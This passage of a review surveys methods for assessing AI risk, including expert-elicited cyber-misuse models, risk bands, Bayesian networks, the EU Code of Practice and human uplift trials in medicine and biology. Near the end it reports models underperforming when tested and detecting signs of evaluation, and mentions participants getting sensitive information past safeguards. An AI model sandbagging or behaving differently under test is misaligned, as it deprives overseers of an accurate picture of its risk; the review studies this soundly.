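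| 2. Build the risk model | Splits each scenario into number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage | 100 groups, with three steps to each success |
| 3. Estimate the baseline | Uses past data to estimate the risk without AI | $10 million a year |
| 4. Choose indicators | Finds test results that bear on each factor | A test of persuasive writing |
| 5. Estimate the uplift | Asks experts how each factor would change if a model could pass the test | 15 attempts and 6% success |
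| 6. Combine the estimates | Runs a Monte Carlo simulation | A spread of losses, with its average |

In the second step, the team has to decide how finely to divide an attack. Narrow questions are easier for an expert to answer, and the answers show where a defence would help most. But a long list of narrow steps leaves out routes that an expert would have implicitly allowed for when answering a broader question. Experts may also imagine different routes for different steps, so the combined figure might be for an attack that nobody could carry out.

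The team checks its baseline estimates with specialists. To test whether such a review would catch bad estimates, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test covered only one expert and one set of estimates.

The fifth step depends on expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical estimates from specialists. The team picks about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). For each task, it asks experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a given stage of the attack if it had an AI model that could do that task but nothing harder. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true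 value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their answers together, unlike in a classic Delphi exercise, and revise them individually.

For a risk model with ten uncertain factors and five tasks, each expert must make 50 estimates, explain them, and then do a second round. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant crime.

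Once the experts have linked test results to losses, the team doesn't have to start again for every new AI model. Anyone can enter a new model's score to get an estimate, or see what the estimate would be if a future model passed every task. But this relies on the score being a reasonable guide to what criminals could do with the model, which many researchers doubt.

### Nine risk models of cyberattacks

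The method's main trial is in cybersecurity. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The models cover attacks ranging from deceptive emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Others cover ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, and sabotage of infrastructure. All nine measure harm as economic damage in dollars.

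They estimated each loss for three levels of AI: none useful to attackers, the best available in October 2025, and a hypothetical system that could do every task in two cybersecurity benchmarks. The best AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase for the amateurs sending deceptive emails. The hypothetical system increased losses further.

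The scenarios had few other patterns in common. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. In some scenarios it mostly increased the number of attacks, and in others it mostly made them more successful or more damaging. This is a reason to be sceptical of claims that AI's main effect on cybercrime is to help beginners, or to speed up professionals, since the effect may depend on the crime.

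In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected loss fell. It would be odd for access to AI to make spies with a major state's resources less effective, since they could choose not to use it. The fall is partly due to who made the estimates. Human experts estimated the uplift only for ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. The simulated specialists reasoned that current AI tools might hinder attackers. They also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers an average that depends on a few very large losses.

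Both human and simulated experts made estimates for the small-business scenario. Their probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, were up to 70% lower. Because the method multiplies these estimates, the gap in the total was much wider, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. The other eight of the nine results rely on simulated experts alone, so the same comparison isn't possible for them.

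The human estimates also had flaws. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

Other assumptions push the results up. The risk models assume that attackers have full use of an AI system's dangerous abilities, with no safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their defences. It isn't clear whether the errors roughly cancel out. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions, and offer them for other experts to criticise. The results for the best available AI are more than a year old.

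### Risk bands

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the tradition that grew out of the reactor study. Assessors place each risk in a band for severity and a band for likelihood instead of trying to produce exact figures. Each band can cover a wide range, such as a factor of ten. Severity has six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, which assessors judge by deaths, economic damage, environmental damage and other effects.

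The two methods also find risks differently. Murray and colleagues pick a few scenarios and study them closely. Wisakanto and colleagues go through a long classification of an AI system's abilities, specialist knowledge, and access to tools and data, and of the parts of society it could affect. For each entry, the assessors ask what harm could follow if that one feature were as strong as it could plausibly be. They trace the harm both forwards from the system and backwards from the damage.

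Wisakanto and colleagues look for harm that a model could cause by doing a task well, such as writing convincing false invoices, as well as harm from doing a task badly, such as misreading payslips. Most ordinary testing looks for the second kind, but they expect competence to cause the larger harms.

They accept less depth to gain breadth, and they defend the choice as preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". When team members disagree widely, the procedure is for them to examine each other's reasons and favour the highest reasonable estimate, to avoid understating the risk.

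Bands avoid some disagreements. If one band runs from $10 million to $100 million a year, two experts who put the fraud loss at $15 million and $25 million will choose the same band. But the $18 million loss with AI and the $15 million loss after the developer adds its safeguard also fall in that band, so the safeguard would appear to achieve nothing. Bands may be enough for an assessor who wants to know whether to worry about fraud at all, but someone deciding whether to spend $2 million on the safeguard needs a closer estimate.

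The tool itself is a spreadsheet, and it was in early user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it.

### A network that triggers a response

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each item has a table of its probabilities given its causes. Unlike simple multiplication, it can represent a shared cause and revise its estimates when new evidence arrives.

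The fraud example needs both. The network would have an item for how capable the AI is, with arrows to the number of attempts and to the success rate. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be strong, with a loss of $32 million, or weak, with a loss of $8 million. The chance of breaking the $30 million limit is then 50%. A tester now runs a trial that strong models pass 80% of the time and weak ones 20%. Out of 100 models, 40 of the 50 strong ones and 10 of the 50 weak ones would pass. A model that passes therefore has a 40 in 50 chance of being strong, and the chance of breaking the limit rises to 80%. If a regulator had said it would order an audit above 60%, it would now order one.

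Murray and colleagues use Bayesian networks too, mainly to combine their estimates for an attack's successive steps. A separate proposal, published in early 2026 by Krystal Jackson and several co-authors, centres on such a network. According to Jackson and colleagues' later review, its purpose is to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in releasing the model. The network includes defences as well as attacks, so bank checks would be a separate item in it, and making them stricter would change the estimated chance that the threshold has been crossed.

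The review acknowledges that the proposal has limits. The arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop, but crime often involves loops. For example, fraudsters adapt to banks' new checks, and the banks respond with others. The tables also grow quickly as causes are added. An item with three yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 8 combinations, and an item with ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of these probabilities, and 50 estimates each was already a heavy burden.

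### What a workshop of 22 experts left open

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published a review that brought these proposals together and drew on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Its eleven authors include Jackson, Murray and Wisakanto, who devised the three methods. The review discusses the methods' weaknesses frankly, but it is not an independent assessment of whether this kind of modelling is worth doing.

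The review identifies five research traditions that the field draws on, each with limitations. Safety engineering provides tree diagrams of failures, but these depend on people being able to list the ways a system might fail. Writers on catastrophic AI risk have produced detailed scenarios, but rarely with probabilities. Cybersecurity specialists already split risk into the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the size of losses, but they designed their methods for human attackers whose abilities change slowly. Bayesian networks can represent how causes depend on each other, but they require many probability tables. A fifth group of researchers, influenced by the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, argues that some risks are intolerable whatever the benefits, but phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too imprecise to enforce.

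Of the two proposals the review compares, Murray and colleagues' scenarios give more detail about how a particular attack unfolds, while the Bayesian network is better suited to deciding whether a threat has crossed a threshold. Most participants expected the field to need several risk models, as climate science and epidemiology do, and thought that agreement on the order of priorities might matter more than agreement on the totals. For example, one team might estimate the yearly fraud loss at $18 million and another at $40 million. If both find that stricter bank checks would prevent more of it than a safeguard in the AI model, an official knows to start with the bank checks.

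The workshop produced a long list of unsolved problems, some of which concern data. Records of real incidents are patchy, and the usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI helped to find or exploit them. As criminals adopt AI, researchers will also lose the baseline of what fraud looks like without it, so uplift trials with volunteers may be the only way to measure what AI adds.

Other problems concern the structure of the models. Researchers don't agree on which type of diagram suits which risk, and two teams that use different types may struggle to compare their results. Most current risk models treat their factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified, since AI abilities tend to improve together. But estimating the links between factors takes a lot of work. Five factors have 10 possible links between pairs, and ten factors have 45. If experts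 have to guess at all 45, the guesses may add more error than they remove. Workshop participants also doubted the value of adding detail when there is little evidence, because the result looks more accurate than it is.

Validation may be the hardest problem. An insurer can check its flood model against decades of floods, but nobody can check an estimate of AI catastrophe this way, because the data would have to come from the catastrophes the estimate is meant to help prevent. The workshop suggested partial solutions. A team can change one input at a time and see how much the estimate changes, which shows where a mistake would matter most. It can also keep a list of its assumptions and revisit the calculation when one of them fails, for instance because a much more capable AI model has come out.

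Researchers can also test a single step of the calculation. For the invoice fraud, they could have volunteers write messages with and without the AI model and measure whether the share of people they persuade rises from 20% to 24%. They would need well over 1,000 attempts in each group to detect such a small difference reliably. Finding that increase would support only one number in the calculation.

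### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that experts' estimates may be unreliable, a doubt that led Koessler and Schuett to prefer verbal methods. If one expert puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 50 and another at 1 in 1,000, and neither has ever seen one, averaging their answers doesn't produce a reliable estimate.

The usual reply is that nobody can avoid the estimate. A company that releases a model has in effect judged the probability of catastrophe to be low enough, and it is better to write that judgement down so that others can criticise it. Murray and colleagues add that the nuclear industry has relied on expert elicitation for decades, but nuclear engineers can often draw on long records of how pumps and valves behave, and AI experts mostly have no such records. The objection is strongest for scenarios such as an AI system escaping human control, where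 there are no comparable past events. It is weaker for fraud, since victims and banks can count much of what they lose. Even an absence of events can help, since, as Murray and colleagues note, the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how common they can be.

A related worry is that a figure looks more reliable than the guesswork behind it. Ranges and bands help, but they can be misleadingly precise too. Murray and colleagues explain that their ranges express the experts' uncertainty within the risk model, not uncertainty about whether the model includes the right things. The estimate of $8 million to $32 million assumes that the criminals go on sending false invoices. If they start phoning finance departments in the managing director's cloned voice, the loss could be far outside that range.

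Because no team can model everything, workshop participants thought that many current estimates amount to lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can still show that one danger is worse than expected, or help to rank defences. But it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe or under a regulator's limit, because the scenarios the team left out might push the risk above that limit.

Some harms are also hard to quantify because people disagree about how to measure them. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for bias or for effects on jobs. Even for cyberattacks, they chose dollars as a common unit for simplicity, while recognising that attacks can also cause psychological and physical harm. Measured in dollars, one company's loss of $200,000 outweighs the theft of $500 from each of 300 pensioners, though many of the pensioners may suffer more than the company does.

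Totals can also hide who is harmed, as the agency's overall error rate did. A risk model that counted only refusals would rate a system that made mistakes at random the same as one that made them mostly about people who write poorly in the official language.

Wisakanto and colleagues leave room for such harms in their classification, which covers effects on individuals and on society. They say assessors can place the findings of a human rights assessment within it. But somebody still has to decide how severe a rights violation is compared with a sum of money, and recording that decision on a severity scale doesn't justify it.

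A better reply is that some considerations can be kept out of the total. The agency could set a separate limit on wrongful refusals for each group of claimants, which would show the difference between the two systems. It could also adopt rules that no estimate can override, such as a right to have a person reconsider any refusal. Touzet and colleagues argue for a similar division in AI generally, with firm guarantees against events that society considers unacceptable and probabilities for the rest. People would still have to argue about which events are unacceptable, without a calculation to help them.

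## Practices on which the surveys agree

The advice on how to run an assessment is much the same even for methods as different as a questionnaire about benefit claims and a simulation of invoice fraud. Assessors should start before the system goes into use and keep assessing it throughout its life. They should also involve the people it affects, put more effort into larger risks, keep records, and get an outsider to check the work. The four approaches mostly accept this advice, but they carry it out so differently that they sometimes share little more than the wording.

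An early survey by Ernst & Young and Trilateral Research, dated 27 January 2022, was meant to report "leading practices" from every field it covered, from law to academic work. It predates NIST's finished framework and the first company policies built on capability thresholds, two of the tools that now dominate the subject.

### What 51 experts agreed on

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) measured agreement by surveying experts instead of comparing documents. In April and May 2023, the team, based at GovAI, invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). Fifty-one replied. Jonas Schuett also co-wrote the review of ten techniques from older industries.

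Most respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. On average, 85% agreed with each statement and fewer than 5% disagreed. These are the average ratings for some of the statements closest to risk assessment:

| What companies should do | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | 1.9 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Commission outside audits of models before release | 1.8 |
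| Keep testing for dangerous capabilities after release | 1.7 |
| Assess risks before training | 1.6 |
| Pause development if a model is dangerous enough | 1.6 |
| Repeat the risk assessment after a significant update | 1.1 |
| Adopt a general risk management framework, such as ISO 31000 | 1.0 |
| Treat use by their own staff like release to customers | 1.0 |
| Notify people whom a model will harm | 0.9 |
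| Let researchers from rival companies examine models before release | 0.7 |

Some of this agreement is on statements that few people would dispute. The highest-rated one was that companies should take "extensive measures to identify, analyze, and evaluate risks" before deployment. Schuett and colleagues suspect that such abstract wording raised the ratings, but they didn't ask respondents for their reasons. They also chose the sample themselves, largely from people with a record in AI safety and governance. About half the respondents worked at AI companies, and they gave higher ratings overall than the academics did (1.54 against 1.16).

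The statement about pausing is a useful test of how far the ratings can be relied on. Company respondents rated it 1.4 and the others 1.9, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Several of the largest companies have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

A quarter of the respondents answered "I don't know" to the statement about general risk management frameworks, the highest share for any statement. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many had never come across the two examples in it, ISO 31000 and NIST's framework. The respondents were chosen as leading experts on the safety of advanced AI. If many of them didn't know the standard process for managing risk, it is less surprising that AI companies have developed practices that don't fit it.

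### Before release and through the system's life

The approaches differ on what "before release" means. A public body using a questionnaire completes it before the system goes live. For a developer, release usually means the day customers get access, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how they decide to do so. Risk managers who borrow methods from older industries want assessment to start even earlier, before the final training run.

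Reassessing a system once it is in use is harder. Seven of the 16 frameworks that Xia and colleagues reviewed, most of them questionnaires, don't specify which stages of a system's life they cover. Six of the other nine cover every stage. The 2022 version of Canada's questionnaire covered planning, design and testing but not operation. If the benefits agency relied on a tool that stopped at testing, the tool would not prompt staff to reassess the system when the benefit rules changed a year later.

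Most developers' frameworks set a schedule for retesting the model, but these retests don't show what is happening to people. Ziosi and colleagues list three kinds of information that would: where organisations have installed a model, how people use the products built on it, and what harm has followed. Companies disclose little about where models are installed, product developers collect usage data inconsistently, and outside the EU, information about harm comes mostly from voluntary reports. A developer that retests every six months may therefore learn that its model has become better at writing false invoices without learning whether fraud has risen.

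A team can update a numerical risk model with little effort when a new AI model comes out, but the number of criminal groups and the strictness of banks' checks also change, and someone has to measure them again.

### Affected people and proportionate effort

Questionnaires do the most to involve affected people, at least in principle. Ziosi and colleagues cite a standard on human well-being from the engineering association IEEE. In its example of self-driving cars, the people to consider include pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates as well as drivers. Yet in all 16 frameworks that Xia and colleagues studied, the assessors are the people who set or enforce an organisation's AI policy, and they assess the development team's work. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for involving anyone else remain limited or underused.

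The other approaches leave even less room for the people affected. A bow tie or a Delphi exercise can include a debt adviser who knows the claimants, if the organisers invite one. Security specialists estimate cybercrime losses, and their calculations represent the victims as a sum of money. A developer with millions of customers may not know whom its model will harm, which may be why 22% of Schuett and colleagues' respondents couldn't say whether companies should notify the people affected.

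Matching effort to risk has broader support. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and official guidelines of seven jurisdictions, most of which call for more work where the stakes are higher. The EU's AI Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties on others, such as medical diagnosis. It requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and places almost no requirements on spam filters. China requires a security evaluation from generative AI services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Singapore and India recommend assessment in proportion to risk in voluntary guidelines.

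Each approach measures the stakes differently, so one system can rank near the top on one scale and near the bottom on another. The AI Act classifies a system by its use, while Canada gives it a score. Developers look at what the model can do, and builders of risk models estimate the expected loss. Koessler and Schuett go partly by complexity, reserving STPA for the complicated parts of a system. The benefits agency's model is high-risk under the Act because of what it decides, even if it would not help a terrorist. The Act requires little more than a label for an ordinary customer service chatbot, even if the underlying model has crossed its developer's threshold for biological weapons.

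### Records and outside review

Every approach produces a written record, whether a completed form, a test report, a safety case or a list of assumptions. Ziosi and colleagues note that a record doesn't reduce risk directly, but that others need it to judge whether a safeguard suits their own use. Many developers publish model cards, short documents about a model's training, intended use and known failures. Studies that Ziosi and colleagues cite find that the sections developers most often leave blank are those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. An assessor would want to see the limitations and evaluation sections first.

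Companies also have a reason to write less about risks. Participants in a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held alongside their survey warned that information about risks a company had identified and disclosed could become evidence in a lawsuit against it.

*AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (2024), by the privacy research group Future of Privacy Forum, found that companies are converging on several practices in their AI impact assessments, such as considering unintended as well as intended uses. It also found that many companies struggle to get the information they need from the developers of the models. The benefits agency would have the same problem if it asked what its model's training data contained.

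The word "assessment" is also ambiguous. EY's *AI assessments enhancing confidence in AI*, a later report from the firm behind the 2022 survey, distinguishes governance assessments of an organisation's internal structures, conformity assessments against laws and standards, and performance assessments of the system itself. EY lists ambiguous terminology and poorly defined subjects among the reasons an assessment can be ineffective. A supplier that had reviewed only its own committee structure could truthfully tell the benefits agency that it had "assessed" a model.

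Outside review has strong support too. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) calls third-party assessors essential for assessment at scale, and experts in the 2023 survey rated outside audits among the highest. But reviewers examine different things under each approach. Canadian peer reviewers check a department's answers against the evidence. Outside testers try to get a model to behave dangerously. The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case examined an argument, and the specialist who caught the three falsified probabilities examined estimates. Someone good at one of these jobs may not be able to do another, and a model that has passed one kind of review could easily fail another.

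### How the EU's Code combines the four approaches

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) combines parts of all four approaches in one procedure. It sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their AI Act duties on systemic risks, the EU's term for large-scale risks.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, a developer that follows the Code looks for sources of risk in what the model can do, in its tendencies, such as making things up, and in the tools, access and setting it will have. The questions about tools, access and setting resemble those in an impact assessment, but they concern customers in general. The developer then tests the model, as it would under its own safety framework, and builds risk models that trace how a danger could turn into harm. It estimates the size of each risk and compares the estimate with its criteria for acceptable risk. If it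 releases the model, it has to justify the decision in a report, much as it would in a safety case. The Code also provides for independent outside assessors under certain conditions, monitoring after release, and reports of serious incidents.

The comparison of estimated risk with the criteria has to include a safety margin, which Ziosi and colleagues say companies often leave out of their own frameworks. Suppose a developer decides that its model may add at most $10 million a year to losses from invoice fraud, and it estimates that the model will add $8 million. Without a margin, the model passes. But testers may have missed some of what the model can do, customers may later connect it to better tools, and fraudsters may find a way around the safeguards. If the developer sets aside a quarter of the limit to allow for these possibilities, the working limit falls to $7.5 million and the model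 fails. The decision then depends on the size of the margin, and a developer that wants to release the model can persuade itself that a smaller one is enough.

The steps of the procedure are stronger than the connections between them. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, as Jackson and colleagues observed, and it accepts risk estimates in several forms. One developer could report that AI-assisted fraud is "unlikely" and its impact "high", while another could report a 2–5% chance of €10–50 million in damage. The Code permits both formats, but a regulator couldn't tell from them which model was riskier.

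There is a decent argument for leaving the term open, because a definition written in 2025 would have tied developers to that year's tests, which quickly become outdated. But an open term works only if people in the field can recognise the best current method. The Code requires developers to keep up with a standard that nobody has yet set, since the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 review, found no fully validated, systematic way of assessing how severe or likely the harms from general-purpose AI would be.

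### Where the agreement ends

Ziosi and colleagues listed 39 unresolved questions across the five steps of risk management and sorted them by cause. Some arise because researchers haven't settled a scientific or technical point, and others because AI practice conflicts with or strains established risk management. The rest are failures of implementation, where people broadly agree on what to do but do it badly or not at all.

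| Step | Conflict with established risk management | Poor implementation | No scientific consensus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Identification | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Analysis | 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Evaluation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Mitigation | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| All steps | 18 | 12 | 8 | 38 |

The table leaves out one identification problem, on how to foresee consequences early in a model's life, whose type is unclear.

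Ziosi and colleagues attribute only eight of the 38 problems to scientific disagreement, and five of those are in analysis. Two of the five are how to keep capability tests valid as models improve and what the tests imply about harm in the real world. The other three are how much access outside assessors need, how to trace harmful output back to a model, and how to make risk models comprehensive enough. None of the eight is in planning or evaluation, the steps where an organisation sets its limits and applies them.

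The largest group, conflict with established risk management, includes how developers set those limits. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the usual principle is that an operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. AI developers mostly set thresholds for capabilities instead of risk, so they can't say which of these ranges their models fall into.

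Established safety rules don't always work well for AI. Guide 51 tells designers to make the product itself safer before they add guards. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that this can work for complex scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. An AI developer therefore can't assume, as an engineer designing a saw can, that changing the design will protect people more reliably than adding guards.

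The 12 implementation problems may be the most embarrassing, because solving them doesn't require new science. For example, standards already call for attention to foreseeable misuse, but Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. The researchers also include shifting baselines for uplift in this group, because small increases can add up unnoticed. If each release adds 10% to the risk of the one before, and each developer compares its model only with that one, the risk almost doubles after seven releases, though no developer has reported an increase of more than 10%.

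Ziosi and colleagues gave each problem a single label, though several could have had two, so their counts for each area are imprecise. They warn that a short list may mean people understand an area too poorly to say what is wrong with it. Listing only four problems in evaluation therefore doesn't show that evaluation has few problems. They also did not treat consultation, monitoring and record-keeping as separate topics, so the list probably understates the problems with the practices on which the approaches agree.

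One of the four evaluation problems is how to add risks together. Company frameworks tend to judge each danger separately, and they rarely explain how to combine those judgments into one about the whole model. Some older industries allow a new risk if the same change reduces other risks by at least as much. Under that rule, a model that added $8 million to invoice fraud but helped banks prevent $10 million of other fraud would be acceptable, though it might not be if every danger had to be tolerable by itself. If the model reduced fraud but wrongly refused more benefit claims, the developer would have no common unit for comparing the two effects.

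## Do tests and ratings measure risk?

The four approaches differ first in what they count as a measurement of risk. A developer may have a test score, a public body a risk level from a questionnaire, and a company's risk manager a coloured square on a grid of likelihood and impact. None of these is a probability of harm combined with its severity, although people often treat them that way.

A test or rating is reliable if it gives consistent results under similar conditions, and valid if it measures what people use it to measure. If two officials at the benefits agency filled in Canada's questionnaire separately and both arrived at Level III, that would be a good sign of reliability. But the form has no question on how many legitimate claims the model refuses, so the officials could agree and still not know how serious that danger is.

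### Eight setups of one model

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke tried eight setups that an organisation might reasonably choose, for example with or without worked examples in the instructions, and compared the labels with those of human coders. Accuracy barely varied, from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the setup.

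If the agency's model behaved like this, staff could reword its instructions, see the same 2% error rate and conclude that nothing had changed, while a partly different group of claimants lost their money.

On 191 questions, about one in six, all eight setups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. The coders may be wrong about some of these, but eight versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that a label is right.

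Reporting choices also affected the results. When Yorke counted only the questions on which all eight setups agreed, the standard setup's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, though no labels had changed. Yorke also flagged every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 for human review. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, depending on the setup. For 40,000 benefit claims, that would mean reviewing anywhere from 360 to 16,400 files. Some of the spread may be an artefact, because in certain setups the software may have read the score before the model reached its answer. But an agency could easily make the same mistake and plan its staffing around the result.

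### From ability to harm

A capability test measures what a model can do. Harm also depends on who wants to cause it, what else they need and who is trying to stop them. In the invoice fraud example, stricter checks by banks halved the yearly loss although the AI model did not change.

Getting from a test score to a claim about harm takes several steps, and Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that good evidence for each step may still not support the final claim. Suppose one study finds that a model writes invoices that accountants rate as convincing, and another finds that clerks often pay convincing invoices from suppliers they know. Both can be right, but neither shows whether clerks would pay a convincing invoice from a stranger, which is what a fraudster would send.

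A model's score depends on how testers run the test. Ziosi and colleagues note that small changes in prompting and implementation can shift results. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) reports that models' behaviour changed when researchers reworded test items without changing the potential harm. Access to tools also matters, because a model that can run code may solve a problem that it can't solve by writing text alone.

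A model that fails a test can sometimes pass it with more computing time, which allows more attempts. Suppose a model breaks into a test network on one attempt in ten. A tester who allows a single attempt will usually record a failure. With ten independent attempts, the model succeeds at least once about 65% of the time, and with 50 attempts, more than 99%. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked has good reason to pay for more attempts.

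### People with AI and people without it

The most direct check on a test score is an experiment that gives AI to some people and not to others, then compares what they achieve. Three recent studies did this. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked members of the British public to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had novices work in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

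| Study | Participants | What the study measured | AI model alone | People with AI | People without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 | Naming a relevant medical condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | Better than with AI |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Accuracy on biology problems | Often better than people with AI | 4.16 times as accurate as without | Baseline |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Completing three core laboratory tasks | Not tested | 5.2% | 6.6% |

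The medical study is the closest to the agency's online assistant. People without the assigned AI models, who mostly used internet searches or what they already knew, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used the models. The models had the medical knowledge, but in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out part of what the model needed. When a model did suggest a relevant condition, people often left it out of their answer.

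Bean and colleagues found almost no relationship between the models' scores on medical exam questions, a standard test, and their results in conversation with participants. They also tried simulated patients, which are much cheaper, but the models did better with them than with people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. The three AI models they tested are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. The agency should still watch real claimants use its assistant, because testing the assistant on the benefit rules won't show whether people mention that they've moved house.

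The two biology studies seem to contradict each other. In Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study, novices with AI outscored experts limited to the internet on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the laboratory study, participants spent eight weeks on tasks that model how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

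AI may still have helped. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others. Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to estimate AI's effect on final success precisely. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

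*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the study using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI models. It suggests the original analysis may have overstated how much the hands-on work held people back. In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and then assemble them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded, so assembly looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate for assembly may have been as high as 41%.

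Choosing fragments is a computer task of the kind AI models were expected to do well, but the models often gave wrong advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect. The 2025 result should not be cited as evidence that the need for practical skill will keep novices from succeeding.

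Even a large effect in such a trial would not necessarily raise risk by the same factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that, if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, respondents expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double. Those forecasts are guesswork about events with almost no precedent.

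Results from other uplift studies are hard to combine. The comparison table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift, and later Anthropic trials that found uplift of 1.7 times for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4. The table also includes a laboratory pilot with ten people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the term specifies neither the study design nor the quantity researchers are estimating.

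### When a failed test supports a claim of low risk

Defenders of capability tests can accept all of this and still argue that a test can rule danger out, even if it can't measure how much danger there is. If a model can't answer basic questions about a pathogen even when testers give it every advantage they can, it is unlikely to guide a novice through making one. The test is easier than the real task, so failing it is informative. Passing it is much weaker evidence of danger, as the laboratory trial showed.

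The other argument for benchmarks is speed. In lessons published by METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's organisers notes that developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. A developer can run a benchmark on every new model. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a research roundup, adds that missing a real biological danger does far more harm than raising a false alarm, so waiting for stronger evidence is risky too.

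The argument holds under four conditions. The harm must require the ability that the model lacks. Reviewers disputed this premise in Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini. Testers must have tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. The model must have performed as well as it could. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models underperformed when tested, and recent models often detect signs that they are being tested. Finally, the model must have failed by a wide enough margin to allow for any further abilities that users draw out later.

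The leading models no longer fail biology tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The METR post concludes that companies could once use benchmarks to help rule out biological risk but can no longer rely on them alone. Companies can still use benchmarks to help rule out risks that require abilities models clearly lack.

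### A matrix that ranks risks backwards

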